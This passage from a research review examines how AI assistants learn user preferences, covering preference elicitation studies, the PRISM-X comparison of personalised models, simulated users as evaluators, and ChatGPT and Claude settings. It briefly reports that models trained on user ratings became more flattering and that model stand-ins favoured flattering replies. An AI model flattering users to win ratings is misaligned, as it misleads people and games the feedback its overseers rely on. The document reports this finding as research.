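None of these results shows how well an assistant that relies on written descriptions or past choices would serve someone over several weeks. A lottery player writes instructions once and never sees how the agent interprets them. Ruth would see the effects of a badly worded instruction within a day and could rewrite it. If the assistant relied on her old choices, it might misjudge what she wanted after she changed jobs. *Tailored to you* (2026) has a design better suited to this question. Participants talked to a model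 about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes each day and answered a survey after every session. One version of the model used an intake questionnaire, another used memory of earlier sessions, and a third used neither.

Simulations can easily cover many sessions, but they leave out the changes in users' preferences that matter here. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one record of a user's lasting preferences and another for the current session. It updates both from the user's next message, treating "thanks" as a good sign and "redo" as a bad one. In tests on mathematics and coding, the system mainly saved users effort and did little to raise the share of tasks completed. But another language model simulated the users, whose preferences stayed the same from session to session.

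### Letting the model ask

A language model can also ask the user questions, writing new ones as it goes, so that she doesn't have to think of everything herself. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They divided 388 people among three tasks and several ways of expressing a preference. In some groups, GPT-4 spent five minutes asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions or inventing examples for the person to judge. In others, people wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases, such as which articles they would like to read.

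Its questions produced better predictions than people's own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, though not all the differences were statistically significant. Yes-or-no questions were the most reliable. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. In a task about which email addresses a website should accept, people's paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This person had probably written a rule for the addresses that came to mind, and a question about a university address would have shown that the rule was incomplete.

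More recent tests with real people show that a longer conversation isn't necessarily more useful. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour. It asked ten open questions about areas of their psychology and several follow-up questions. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas in everyday settings. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of the answers from the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have scored 40.7%. With so few participants, the interview might still help a little, but the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than about three percentage points.

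Su and colleagues then had a different model search the transcripts for the causes of the errors. For 85% of the errors it examined, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality. With the follow-up questions included, GPT-5 could identify 54% of people's Myers-Briggs types within two guesses, compared with 33% without them. So an interview about someone's life has the same weakness as a trait report: it describes the person in general, but predicting her choice in a dilemma requires knowing which things she would give up for others.

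Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, directly compared an interview with an example. They interviewed 293 American homeowners about windows and doors for about half an hour. An AI interviewer asked some of them tailored follow-up questions, and the rest answered a fixed list. A model predicted how each person would rate advertisements that the interview had not mentioned. Its average error was about 1.03 points on a five-point scale with either kind of interview, and about 1.08 with demographic details alone. When Deng and colleagues added each person's response to one similar advertisement, the error fell to 0.85.

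One relevant example therefore helped more than the whole interview, but it wasn't purely a choice, because it included the person's explanation of her rating. Much of the benefit may have come from learning how generously she rates. A similar example did not significantly improve predictions of how people ranked a set of advertising claims, and generosity makes no difference to a ranking.

### Letting the user correct the model

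The opposite approach is to write the description from a person's past choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets about opinions, offensive language and moral judgements, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings. They usually predicted more than demographics did, except in a political survey, where party affiliation was highly informative. Like Claude's lottery instructions, these profiles summarise behaviour and are not self-descriptions, but people can read them and object.

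*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a research assistant that shows users what it has inferred about them and lets them edit those inferences or switch them off. Such corrections are useful because two people may care about the same quality, but one may want more of it and the other less. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which describes an assistant that offers help unprompted, concludes that learning from a whole population can identify the qualities people care about but can't fully determine which direction each user prefers.

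*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports the best test of combining choices with corrections. The system has a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another, then condenses these into ten qualities, such as humour or suspense in films. About 450 people made 20 choices between films, and another 450 made 20 between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their tastes. One group could confirm or delete each inference, and another could move it to any of five levels, from wanting to skip a quality to loving it.

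The system then finds the feature weights θ that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ stands for the weights implied by the person's corrections. The λ term is the one from film recommenders, which pulls every weight towards zero. The μ term pulls them towards what the person has said. Like the starting guess for a new film user, the corrections count for less as choices accumulate. In the experiments, corrections did help most after the first few choices and made little difference by the end.

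The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the accuracy of the same model without them.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or delete | +4.5 | −0.7 (no clear effect) |
| Move to another level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the model that used their corrections and one from the model that didn't. On average they preferred the corrected version in all four groups, including the one where corrections had not improved predictions of film choices. They may have preferred it only because they recognised statements they had approved a few minutes earlier. Even if a user calls their profile accurate, a developer should still check it against the user's later choices.

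Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the first stage of their method to AI responses, but did not test the result on users. This stage produced 15 qualities, including conciseness, which together captured 6% of the measured variation between responses, compared with 15% for the ten film qualities. Some of the remaining variation is probably in subject matter, which may not affect what Ruth likes. But if she prefers one response for a reason outside the 15 qualities, the system has no statement about that reason for her to correct.

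## What happens when a model is given a user's profile

A company can use a user's self-descriptions in two ways. It can add them to the assistant's prompt so that the replies suit the user, or it can have another model play the user and say which replies they would like. Researchers often use such stand-ins because they are much faster and cheaper than real people. Tailoring is worthwhile only if the user prefers the tailored replies to the standard ones, and a stand-in is useful only if it chooses the replies the user would choose. Kirk and colleagues tested both uses on the same people in *PRISM-X*.

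### Four assistants compared blind

In September 2025, the 530 returning PRISM participants completed four rounds of conversation, one on any topic they liked, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, read replies from four unnamed models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

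All four models were versions of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. The first was the generic version. The second was trained further on everyone's ratings in PRISM. The third was trained on the same ratings but also had a set of numbers learned for each person. The fourth had no further training but received a profile of the person in its prompt.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model (out of 100) | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the generic model |
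|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the person's own block | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everybody's ratings. The personal block added 3.3 percentage points to the share of first choices, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and 1.5 points to the ratings. In the final rankings, the personal model's advantage was too small to detect. In the researchers' statistical model of those rankings, a person would place the personal model above the pooled one 51% of the time (95% interval: 49% to 53%).

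The small gain may understate what personal data can do. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model was already partly personal, because it had learned from these same people, who may have come back with similar questions. Each person's block was also a blend of ten shared components, which limited how distinctive it could be. But the gain may also overstate the effect. Nobody talked to a model that carried another participant's block, so some of the advantage could come from the different training method rather than from anything the model learned about the person.

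Participants also picked the opening reply that felt most personalised to them. They picked the pooled model's reply more often than the generic model's, although the pooled model had no information about who was writing. The prompted model had a profile of them, but they picked its reply least often. The reply they found most personalised was also their favourite in 79.4% of trials. People seem to find a reply personal when they like it, so their sense that a reply is personalised is weak evidence that the assistant has information about them.

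### Why the profile did not help

For about half the participants in *PRISM-X*, the profile held only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For the others, it also held the written instruction they had given in 2023 and a summary that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated from their details, instruction and past choices. The study therefore did not test self-description alone, because the fuller profile mixed what people said they wanted with what they had chosen and GPT-4o's interpretation of both.

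The paper includes an example profile of a retired man aged between 55 and 64. The text presented as his description of his preferences says that people achieve more when they work together, and it doesn't mention AI. GPT-4o concluded that he favoured informative, concise and neutral replies and tended to reject verbose ones. Much of this wording also appears in the sample profile that the researchers gave GPT-4o to imitate, so it is hard to tell how much of the summary came from the man.

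The fuller profiles did no better than the demographic ones. The estimated difference in ratings was 0.9 points in favour of the fuller profiles, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 3.7. (A footnote in the paper gives average ratings of 52 for demographic profiles and 59 for summaries, but these figures don't fit the detailed results and look more like the averages for the two sizes of model that the researchers used.)

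A model that followed the retired man's profile would keep its replies short, and short replies tended to lose. The prompted model's opening replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two models with further training. The odds that a participant would pick a reply were 1.57 times as high for every extra 100 characters, so being 44 characters shorter should multiply the odds by 1.57^(−0.44), or about 0.82. The prompted model's odds were 0.80 times the generic model's, so length alone could account for nearly all of the loss. When the researchers adjusted for length directly, that ratio rose to 0.98. In ratings given after whole conversations, the prompted model remained about two points behind.

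The same adjustment for length cut the pooled model's odds from 1.31 times the generic model's to 1.02, and the personal model's from 1.46 to 1.14. The personal block may therefore have captured some preferences besides one for longer replies. But if the profiles made the replies shorter, any resulting losses are still an effect of the profiles. An assistant that wrote less because Ruth had ticked "concise" would be doing what she asked, but it could still lose a comparison like this one.

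The size of the model made a larger difference than the contents of the profile. Half the participants had a prompted model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), the same size as the other three models. The rest had one with 70 billion, and people rated it 6.0 points lower. The prompted models lost 3.6 points on average, which implies that the smaller one lost about 0.6 points and the larger one about 6.6, so adding a profile to the small model made little difference. Nobody tried the larger model without a profile, so its low ratings may have had nothing to do with personalisation.

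Kirk and colleagues did not try to optimise their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. Their result is a reason not to assume that a profile helps, but it doesn't show what a current assistant could do with a good profile.

### Lasting instructions and acceptable methods

The profiles were nearly two years old, but people's stated wishes had hardly changed. When asked about what they had written in 2023, 92% still agreed with it, and just over half left the text exactly as it was when invited to edit it. Those who edited it changed 121 characters on average. The researchers sorted people's wishes into 20 topics, and only the wish for personally tailored guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, so greater experience with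 AI had done little to change what people said they wanted from it.

This was an easy test of stability, because participants saw their old answer before judging it. Someone who would have written something different from scratch might still agree that an AI should be accurate and polite. Only about a third of the original participants returned, and they may differ from the rest. Still, such lasting agreement makes it unlikely that the profiles failed mainly because they were out of date.

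Participants also rated six ways of personalising an assistant on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| What the assistant would learn from | Acceptability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Instructions the person writes | 76 |
| The person's ratings of replies | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood and personality | 50 |
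| Physical reactions, such as facial expressions | 36 |

The two methods that ask people for their preferences averaged 74.2, and the four that infer them averaged 52.5. People would rather tell an assistant what they want than have it guess, even where they thought guessing would be useful. Chat history, for example, lost more points for comfort and control than for usefulness. The low score for psychological characteristics applies to an assistant that learns them over time. People might object less to a questionnaire they chose to fill in.

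Written instructions were the most acceptable method, but the profiles that included them did not make replies more popular. Ratings of replies were almost as acceptable and brought at least a small gain, so a company has little reason to avoid asking for them. However, the models trained on ratings also became more flattering, and flattery raises short-term ratings.

### Models in the user's place

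Kirk and colleagues created stand-ins for the participants by giving GPT-4o each person's demographic details, written instruction and description of their values. In one version of the test, GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations from a round and ranked the models. In the other, it talked to the four models itself about the same kind of subject and then ranked them.

The models' overall popularity with the stand-ins closely matched their popularity with people, with a correlation of 0.99 in one version and 0.98 in the other, though these figures are based on only four models. The stand-ins that read real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, which would have misled a developer deciding whether personal training was worthwhile.

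For individuals, the researchers report how often a stand-in identified the person's favourite model. They also report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.22 means 61% of pairs were in the right order. The overall popularity row in the next table is an estimate from the researchers' statistical model of people's rankings.

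| Basis for predicting a person's ranking | Favourite identified | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Stand-in that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Overall popularity, the same for everyone | about 31% | about 59% |
| Stand-in that read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings in the same round | 68.8% | 79% |

The stand-ins that held their own conversations did no better than a ranking of the models by popularity, which doesn't depend on the individual. Those that read the real conversations did somewhat better, but the transcripts included the person's own messages, with any thanks or complaints. No stand-in read the transcripts without a profile, so the experiment doesn't show that the profiles helped.

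GPT-4o's own preferences could explain why the stand-ins' average ranking was accurate. Like the participants, the stand-ins favoured longer, more specific and more flattering replies. A judge that shares most people's preferences will rank models much as a large group does, even if it learns nothing about the user from the profile.

Some of the individual errors came from the order in which the stand-ins saw the models. Stand-ins that held their own conversations ranked the first model they saw best in 44.9% of trials and the last in only 7.2%. People ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias favoured no particular model, but it added a lot of noise to each judgement.

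The stand-ins also made unrealistic conversation partners. They preferred safe policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also raised abortion and immigration. On a ten-point scale of flattery towards the assistant, stand-ins averaged 3.4 and people 1.2. The stand-ins were much more likely to recite details from their profiles. This could make personalisation look easier than it is, because an assistant can learn what users want when they keep repeating it.

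Dong and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that agreement fell when a model judged on behalf of a particular person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulations represented speakers of African American English and Indian English least well.

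A short profile also leaves most of a person unspecified. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes how a model given the same profile can end up simulating different people in different test conditions. Suppose the profile specifies only that the user is a 30-year-old man. The model might play an engineer when talking to a technical assistant and a lonely person when talking to a chatty one. If the engineer gives a higher score, the developer can't tell whether the technical assistant was better or was just scored by a different kind of person. Adding relevant details to the profile reduces the problem.

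### What models infer from demographics

Simulated users are usually given demographic details. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested how well four language models could predict people's survey answers from such details. They mainly compared the models with a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar details.

On ten questions about social attitudes in the United States, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model matched it, and a simple regression on the same details reached 62.2%. On 16 questions about values, asked in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time. The language models, when asked for a single answer, were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time. The larger models did not beat the table either.

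The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in one model's answers they explained about 67%. A company that relied on those answers would greatly overestimate how partisan trust in banks is.

Part of this exaggeration comes from asking for one answer. Suppose that 55% of younger users and 45% of older users prefer short replies, and that the two groups are the same size. The share of variation that age explains is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance:

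0.05² / 0.25 = 1%

If a model knows only a user's age and must name one answer per person, it does best by answering "short" for every younger user and "long" for every older one. It will be right 55% of the time, but age will explain 100% of the variation in its answers. A model can therefore exaggerate the differences between groups and still predict people's answers as well as the lookup table does. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues still found exaggeration when they asked the models for the probability of each answer.

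An assistant that applied the same rule would write long replies for every older user and disappoint 45% of them. The survey questions were not about AI replies, but the results are consistent with the reanalysis of PRISM, in which adding demographics and experience with AI made a pooled model's predictions worse.

### Personality labels in an invented population

At first sight, personality looks much more useful. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models five of a user's preferences on other subjects and asked them to choose among four replies to a new question. Google's small Gemma 3 was right 26% of the time without preferences and 29% with preferences that reflected a mixture of traits. When all five preferences reflected the trait that mattered for the question, its accuracy rose to 63%, and Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%.

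But this test had no real users, and its preferences, questions and correct replies were all synthetic. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 preferences for each level, high or low, of a Big Five trait, and a language model then removed any that did not logically reflect the assigned trait. Their pattern also appeared in an older set of 1,000 preferences, which were also synthetic.

The benchmark's rules for labelling traits assume the link between traits and preferences that its users might hope to test. For example, they imply that a highly neurotic traveller will choose a three-hour layover over a 45-minute one for peace of mind. A real traveller might be anxious and also hate waiting in airports, but the benchmark largely excludes such people because it links each preference to the trait by design.

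Zhao and colleagues asked 15 people to check the data. They took a personality test and then received questions that matched their dominant trait. They approved of the supposedly correct reply 91% of the time. That is encouraging, but some replies may appeal to nearly everyone. To test whether the trait made the difference, the study would have needed people at the other end of the trait to judge the same replies.

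The traits were of limited use to the small model, even in this invented population. When it was given trait labels without the preferences themselves, it was only 38% accurate. It chose correctly every time for users high in openness and never for users low in extraversion or agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards answers that sound positive. If Ruth's profile said she was disagreeable, a model with the same bias might keep choosing what an agreeable person would like.

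### Benchmarks that assume the link

*PACIFIC* shows that a model can recognise preferences written to express the same trait, but not whether real people's preferences follow their traits. Any benchmark that uses simulated users whose preferences match their profiles has the same limitation.

Suppose a developer tests two assistants on a simulated Ruth whose profile says "concise". One assistant reads the profile and writes short replies, while the other ignores it and writes long ones. If the simulated Ruth follows her profile in 95% of comparisons, the short replies win 95% of the time. If the real Ruth picks the longer reply in 70% of comparisons, the short replies win only 30% of the time with her, and the developer would choose the wrong assistant. The test couldn't reveal this error, because the same profile determined both the short replies and the simulated Ruth's choices.

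The instructions for the *PRISM-X* stand-ins had this weakness. GPT-4o had to rank the models solely by the person's preferences, especially the written instruction, whereas people may not follow what they once wrote. This did no harm there, because Kirk and colleagues compared the stand-ins' rankings with those of the people they represented. Most developers who use simulated users have no rankings from real people to compare them with.

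Even an imperfect stand-in carries some information, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let a be the share of pairs that the stand-in puts in the same order as the real person, and b the share in which a new method of prediction agrees with the stand-in. The method agrees with the person when both agreements hold or when both fail. If the two are independent, the chance is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b

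The stand-ins that read real conversations had a = 0.61, so 2a − 1 is 0.22, and each percentage point gained on the benchmark adds only about a fifth of a point of agreement with the person. If a method's agreement with such a stand-in rises from 80% to 95%, its agreement with the person rises from about 57% to 60%.

The true gain could be even smaller, because a method and a stand-in that read the same profile will tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement may rise most on the choices where the profile is wrong about the person.

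Researchers can avoid this circularity by checking predictions against real people's choices that were withheld from both the method and the stand-in. Some newer simulators also learn from records of how people behave, so data rather than a written rule determines how closely a simulated user follows its profile. Swapping the profiles is another easy check. If a stand-in predicts Ruth's real choices just as well with a stranger's profile, its predictions weren't based on anything specific to her.

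## Settings and custom instructions in deployed assistants

ChatGPT and Claude have settings much like Ruth's tick for "concise". Both let users pick a preset style, write instructions and add to what the assistant remembers about them. Unlike answers to a research questionnaire, these self-descriptions change the assistant's replies straight away, so a poor description gives the user worse replies.

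### What users can set

OpenAI released several new presets for ChatGPT in November 2025. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo explained that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December. Anthropic describes Claude's options in *Understanding Claude's personalization features* and *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style*, and Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* covers Claude's memory.

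| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Preset styles | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical | Formal, Concise, Explanatory |
| Finer control of style | More or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists | A custom style based on a writing sample or a description |
| Written instructions | Up to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans | For the whole account or for a project |
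| Memory | A summary that updates automatically and that users can correct | Users can add to it or keep a chat out of it |

ChatGPT's four finer controls don't include length, the feature most strongly associated with ratings in PRISM. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the "less warmth" option keeps answers the same length. Ruth could choose Efficient, but she would lose the small talk along with the extra words. She could also ask for brevity in her own words. Even the free plan's limit is about six times the average length of the instructions people wrote in the lottery experiment, so she is unlikely to run out of space.

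Memory mixes what users say about themselves with what the assistant infers. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT now builds its summary of a user in the background from many conversations. Users can correct an entry or mark it "Don't mention this again", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. A user who leaves an entry alone may agree with it or may never have read it.

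### How a setting competes with a request

Deployed assistants typically apply a setting by adding text to the prompt. In *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, OpenAI advises developers who want a similar effect in their own software to use a system message, which is text the model receives along with the conversation. If Ruth asks for brevity in her settings, her request is one of several instructions in the prompt, and the model has to work out which ones apply.

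OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. Default styles rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls these defaults the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

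If Ruth has chosen the Efficient preset but asks for a thorough explanation of her mortgage, she should get one. OpenAI warns that a saved memory can weaken a preset, and that a preset may not affect the emails, code or résumés a user asks for.

Some self-descriptions never influence the answer. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced "Fast answers" to common factual questions, which don't draw on memory or past chats. Users can turn the feature off. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of it, and the user may not know which part. To find out whether settings please people, a company first has to find out which answers the settings affected.

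### What an untouched setting means

OpenAI's help pages on presets, characteristics and custom instructions don't give figures for how many people change, keep or reverse a setting. Figures for a related choice show how much defaults can matter. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a slower "reasoning" model usually had to pick one from a menu. GPT-5 began choosing for them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of Plus subscribers using reasoning on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%. The new model's quality and higher usage limits may explain some of the increase.

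People tend to stay with whatever option applies automatically, which psychologists call a default effect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would take an option when neither choice was the default, an effect of that size would mean that about 37% take it when they have to opt in and 63% when they have to opt out. Changing a default takes effort, but people may also read it as a recommendation or come to see it as something they would lose by switching.

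The true average may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how options are presented, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. That collection mixed defaults with reminders, labels and other methods, so it doesn't show that defaults have no effect. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that automatic enrolment in an American company's pension plan raised participation among newer employees from 49% to 86%. Effects also varied widely among the 58 studies, so their average is a poor guide to the effect of a default setting in a ChatGPT menu.

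An untouched setting is weaker evidence that a user is satisfied when fewer dissatisfied users would have changed it. Suppose 40% of users would prefer shorter answers, but only one in ten of those ever changes the setting. Out of 100 users, four change it, and 36 of the other 96 would still prefer shorter answers. Learning that a user has left the setting alone lowers the chance that they want shorter answers only from 40% to 37.5%.

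If a user chooses "concise", they will get short answers by default, and they may keep the setting long after they have stopped wanting it.

### Choosing too early and too broadly

People can choose a setting before they know how they will feel about it after regular use. OpenAI gives sample answers for each preset, and the Cynical explanation of photosynthesis begins "Plants have figured out how to eat sunlight, which is frankly showing off". A new user can tell whether she finds that funny, but not whether she still will after thirty such answers in a working day. Experience doesn't always change what people want, however. PRISM participants' written instructions barely changed in two years.

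A setting also affects tasks that the user didn't have in mind when choosing it. When someone picks a new preset, ChatGPT applies it to every chat, including existing ones. Someone might choose the Efficient preset while repairing a spreadsheet and then get the same clipped manner when they are upset. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is worried because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and the Efficient answer begins "You are assuming intent from silence."

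Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle implies that a narrower setting should predict satisfaction better than a general one. Ruth could use Claude's project instructions to ask for brevity only in her spreadsheet project, but she would have to write separate instructions for each project.

### Ignored and overused preferences

A user may also be unhappy with a sensible setting because the model doesn't follow it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) reported that, without reminders, models' accuracy in following preferences fell below 10% in conversations of more than ten turns. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, which also did worse in longer conversations and when users hinted at their preferences instead of stating them.

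More recent results are much better for instructions that users state plainly. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models standing instructions, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. Success rates ranged from 62% to 100% across the models. The average was 91% at the third turn and 90% at the twelfth. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures.

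In 70 of those failures, the model could still state the instruction when asked. A reply had to answer the question well and follow the instruction to count as a success, so some of these failures may have been poor answers rather than breaches of the instruction. Still, if Ruth asks her assistant whether it remembers her wish for brevity, a correct reply doesn't guarantee that its next answer will be short.

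Repeating the instruction to the model before it answered recovered 62% of the lost compliance. But when the user had changed an instruction and the software still had the old one on record, a fuller version of this method enforced the old instruction in 74% of cases.

OpenAI has measured a different task, how well ChatGPT applies preferences from earlier chats. ChatGPT's score rose from 31% for its 2024 memory system to 55% in 2025 and 71% in 2026, according to The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. OpenAI's example of success is suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. A test made up of such cases would reward a model for applying preferences but wouldn't check whether it sets them aside when it should.

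*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether assistants can tell when a user's preference applies, using 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference suited only one. In one pair, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second situation, their remaining credit covers only coffee from a self-service urn, and Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later.

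Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs of written answers. Both answers were appropriate in only 4% to 18% of pairs, compared with 24% to 66% when the models chose from four ready-made replies. Even where a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it usually applied the preference in both when it wrote its own answers. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) likewise measures the decision to apply a preference separately from the model's written answer.

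Making models more responsive to preferences may not solve this. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that the models that most often applied preferences where they were appropriate also most often misapplied them in formal messages.

Zhu and Yuan, Guo and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues used invented users or scenarios and relied largely on language models to score the answers. These tests can show that a model failed to follow a preference, or followed it too rigidly, but not that a real user's wish was mistaken, since some real coffee lovers might welcome the advice to skip the coffee urn.

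A developer can check whether a setting changed the answers before using ratings to judge whether the user was wrong about what they wanted. If a user turns on "concise" and the answers are no shorter, the model isn't following the setting. If the answers are shorter and the user likes them less, either the user was wrong about wanting concise answers or they didn't suit those requests. Suppose following the setting adds 5 points to the user's rating, but the model follows it only 70% of the time. Turning it on will then add an average of 3.5 points, and ratings alone won't show whether the missing 1.5 points are due to the user's mistake about what they wanted or the model's failure to follow the setting.

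### The return of GPT-4o

People may not mention that they prefer a feature until a company removes it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Many users protested online. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth, and others had built their work around the model. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The complaints about losing GPT-4o showed that some people cared strongly about a particular model, which a menu of tones might never have revealed, but not how many people felt that way. Ten thousand complaints could mean that about ten thousand people minded, or that ten million did and one in a thousand complained. Users who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post about it. The complaints also don't distinguish people who liked GPT-4o's answers from people who were annoyed at losing a familiar tool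 without warning.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates the preference for GPT-4o, because only subscribers could choose it, they had to select it from a menu, and those who cared most may already have left. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people.

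OpenAI handled a later change more gradually. When it replaced the default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The number who keep it is still a poor measure of preference, because users who do nothing get the new model. To learn what users who don't speak up prefer, OpenAI could ask a random sample of them to choose between unlabelled answers from both models.

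### How to test whether a setting helps

Comparing the satisfaction of users who customised their assistant with that of users who didn't is a poor way to evaluate settings, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose that 80% of frequent users and 60% of occasional users are satisfied whatever their settings, and that the two groups are the same size. If 30% of frequent users and 5% of occasional users customise, 77% of customisers will be satisfied, compared with 68% of everyone else, a gap of nearly nine percentage points even though the settings have no effect.

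The bias could also run the other way, if people look for settings because they are unhappy. Comparing each user before and after a change doesn't solve the problem, because people may change a setting after an unusually irritating day, and the next day would probably have been better anyway.

Randomisation avoids these problems. A developer could recruit users who have chosen "concise" and agreed to be tested without being told when. For a month, the assistant would follow the setting for a random half of them and use the standard style for the others. The developer would check that the first group's answers were shorter, then compare the two groups' satisfaction.

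Users' later edits to their settings would help explain the result. If people turn a setting off more often when the assistant follows it, the wish was probably mistaken or too broad. If they add a firmer request for brevity after the assistant ignores their setting, they probably meant it.

The developer could also occasionally ask users in both groups to choose blind between a concise and a standard answer to the same request. If users really choose the concise answer 52% of the time, the developer would need about 4,900 comparisons from different users to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. A large company could easily collect that many.

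The experiment should also give concise answers to a random half of users who never asked for them, because concise answers might be better for everyone. The table shows invented average ratings out of 100.

| | Standard answers | Concise answers | Effect of concise answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who chose "concise" | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Users who did not | 70 | 64 | −6 |

The effects differ by 8 points, so the setting distinguishes users who react differently to brevity. It is also worth following, because doing so raises ratings by 2 points among the people who chose it. If following it lowered their ratings by 1 point instead, the effects would still differ by 5 points, but the setting would not be worth following. Ruth's ratings would fall in this way if she liked long answers less than most people do but still preferred them to short ones.

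Such an experiment should exclude some instructions. If the assistant ignored them for a month, a user who has mentioned a nut allergy could be harmed, and a user who needs plain text for a screen reader could be unable to use the assistant.

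## When choices are a poor measure of what people want

Most of the evidence so far comes from checking whether self-descriptions predict what people choose or rate highly. If Ruth ticks "concise" and then picks long answers, her tick counts as wrong. But people sometimes make choices they would rather not make. Someone who says she wants to be asleep by eleven and then watches videos until one may have described her wishes accurately. A service that learned from her viewing would help keep her up late the next night too.

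Suppose Ruth instructs her assistant to tell her when she is wrong. When she sees one answer that corrects her and one that agrees with her, she picks the correction 40% of the time. A week later, she says the correction was the more useful answer in 65% of the same cases. Her instruction predicts her choices worse than a coin toss, but it predicts her later judgement fairly well.

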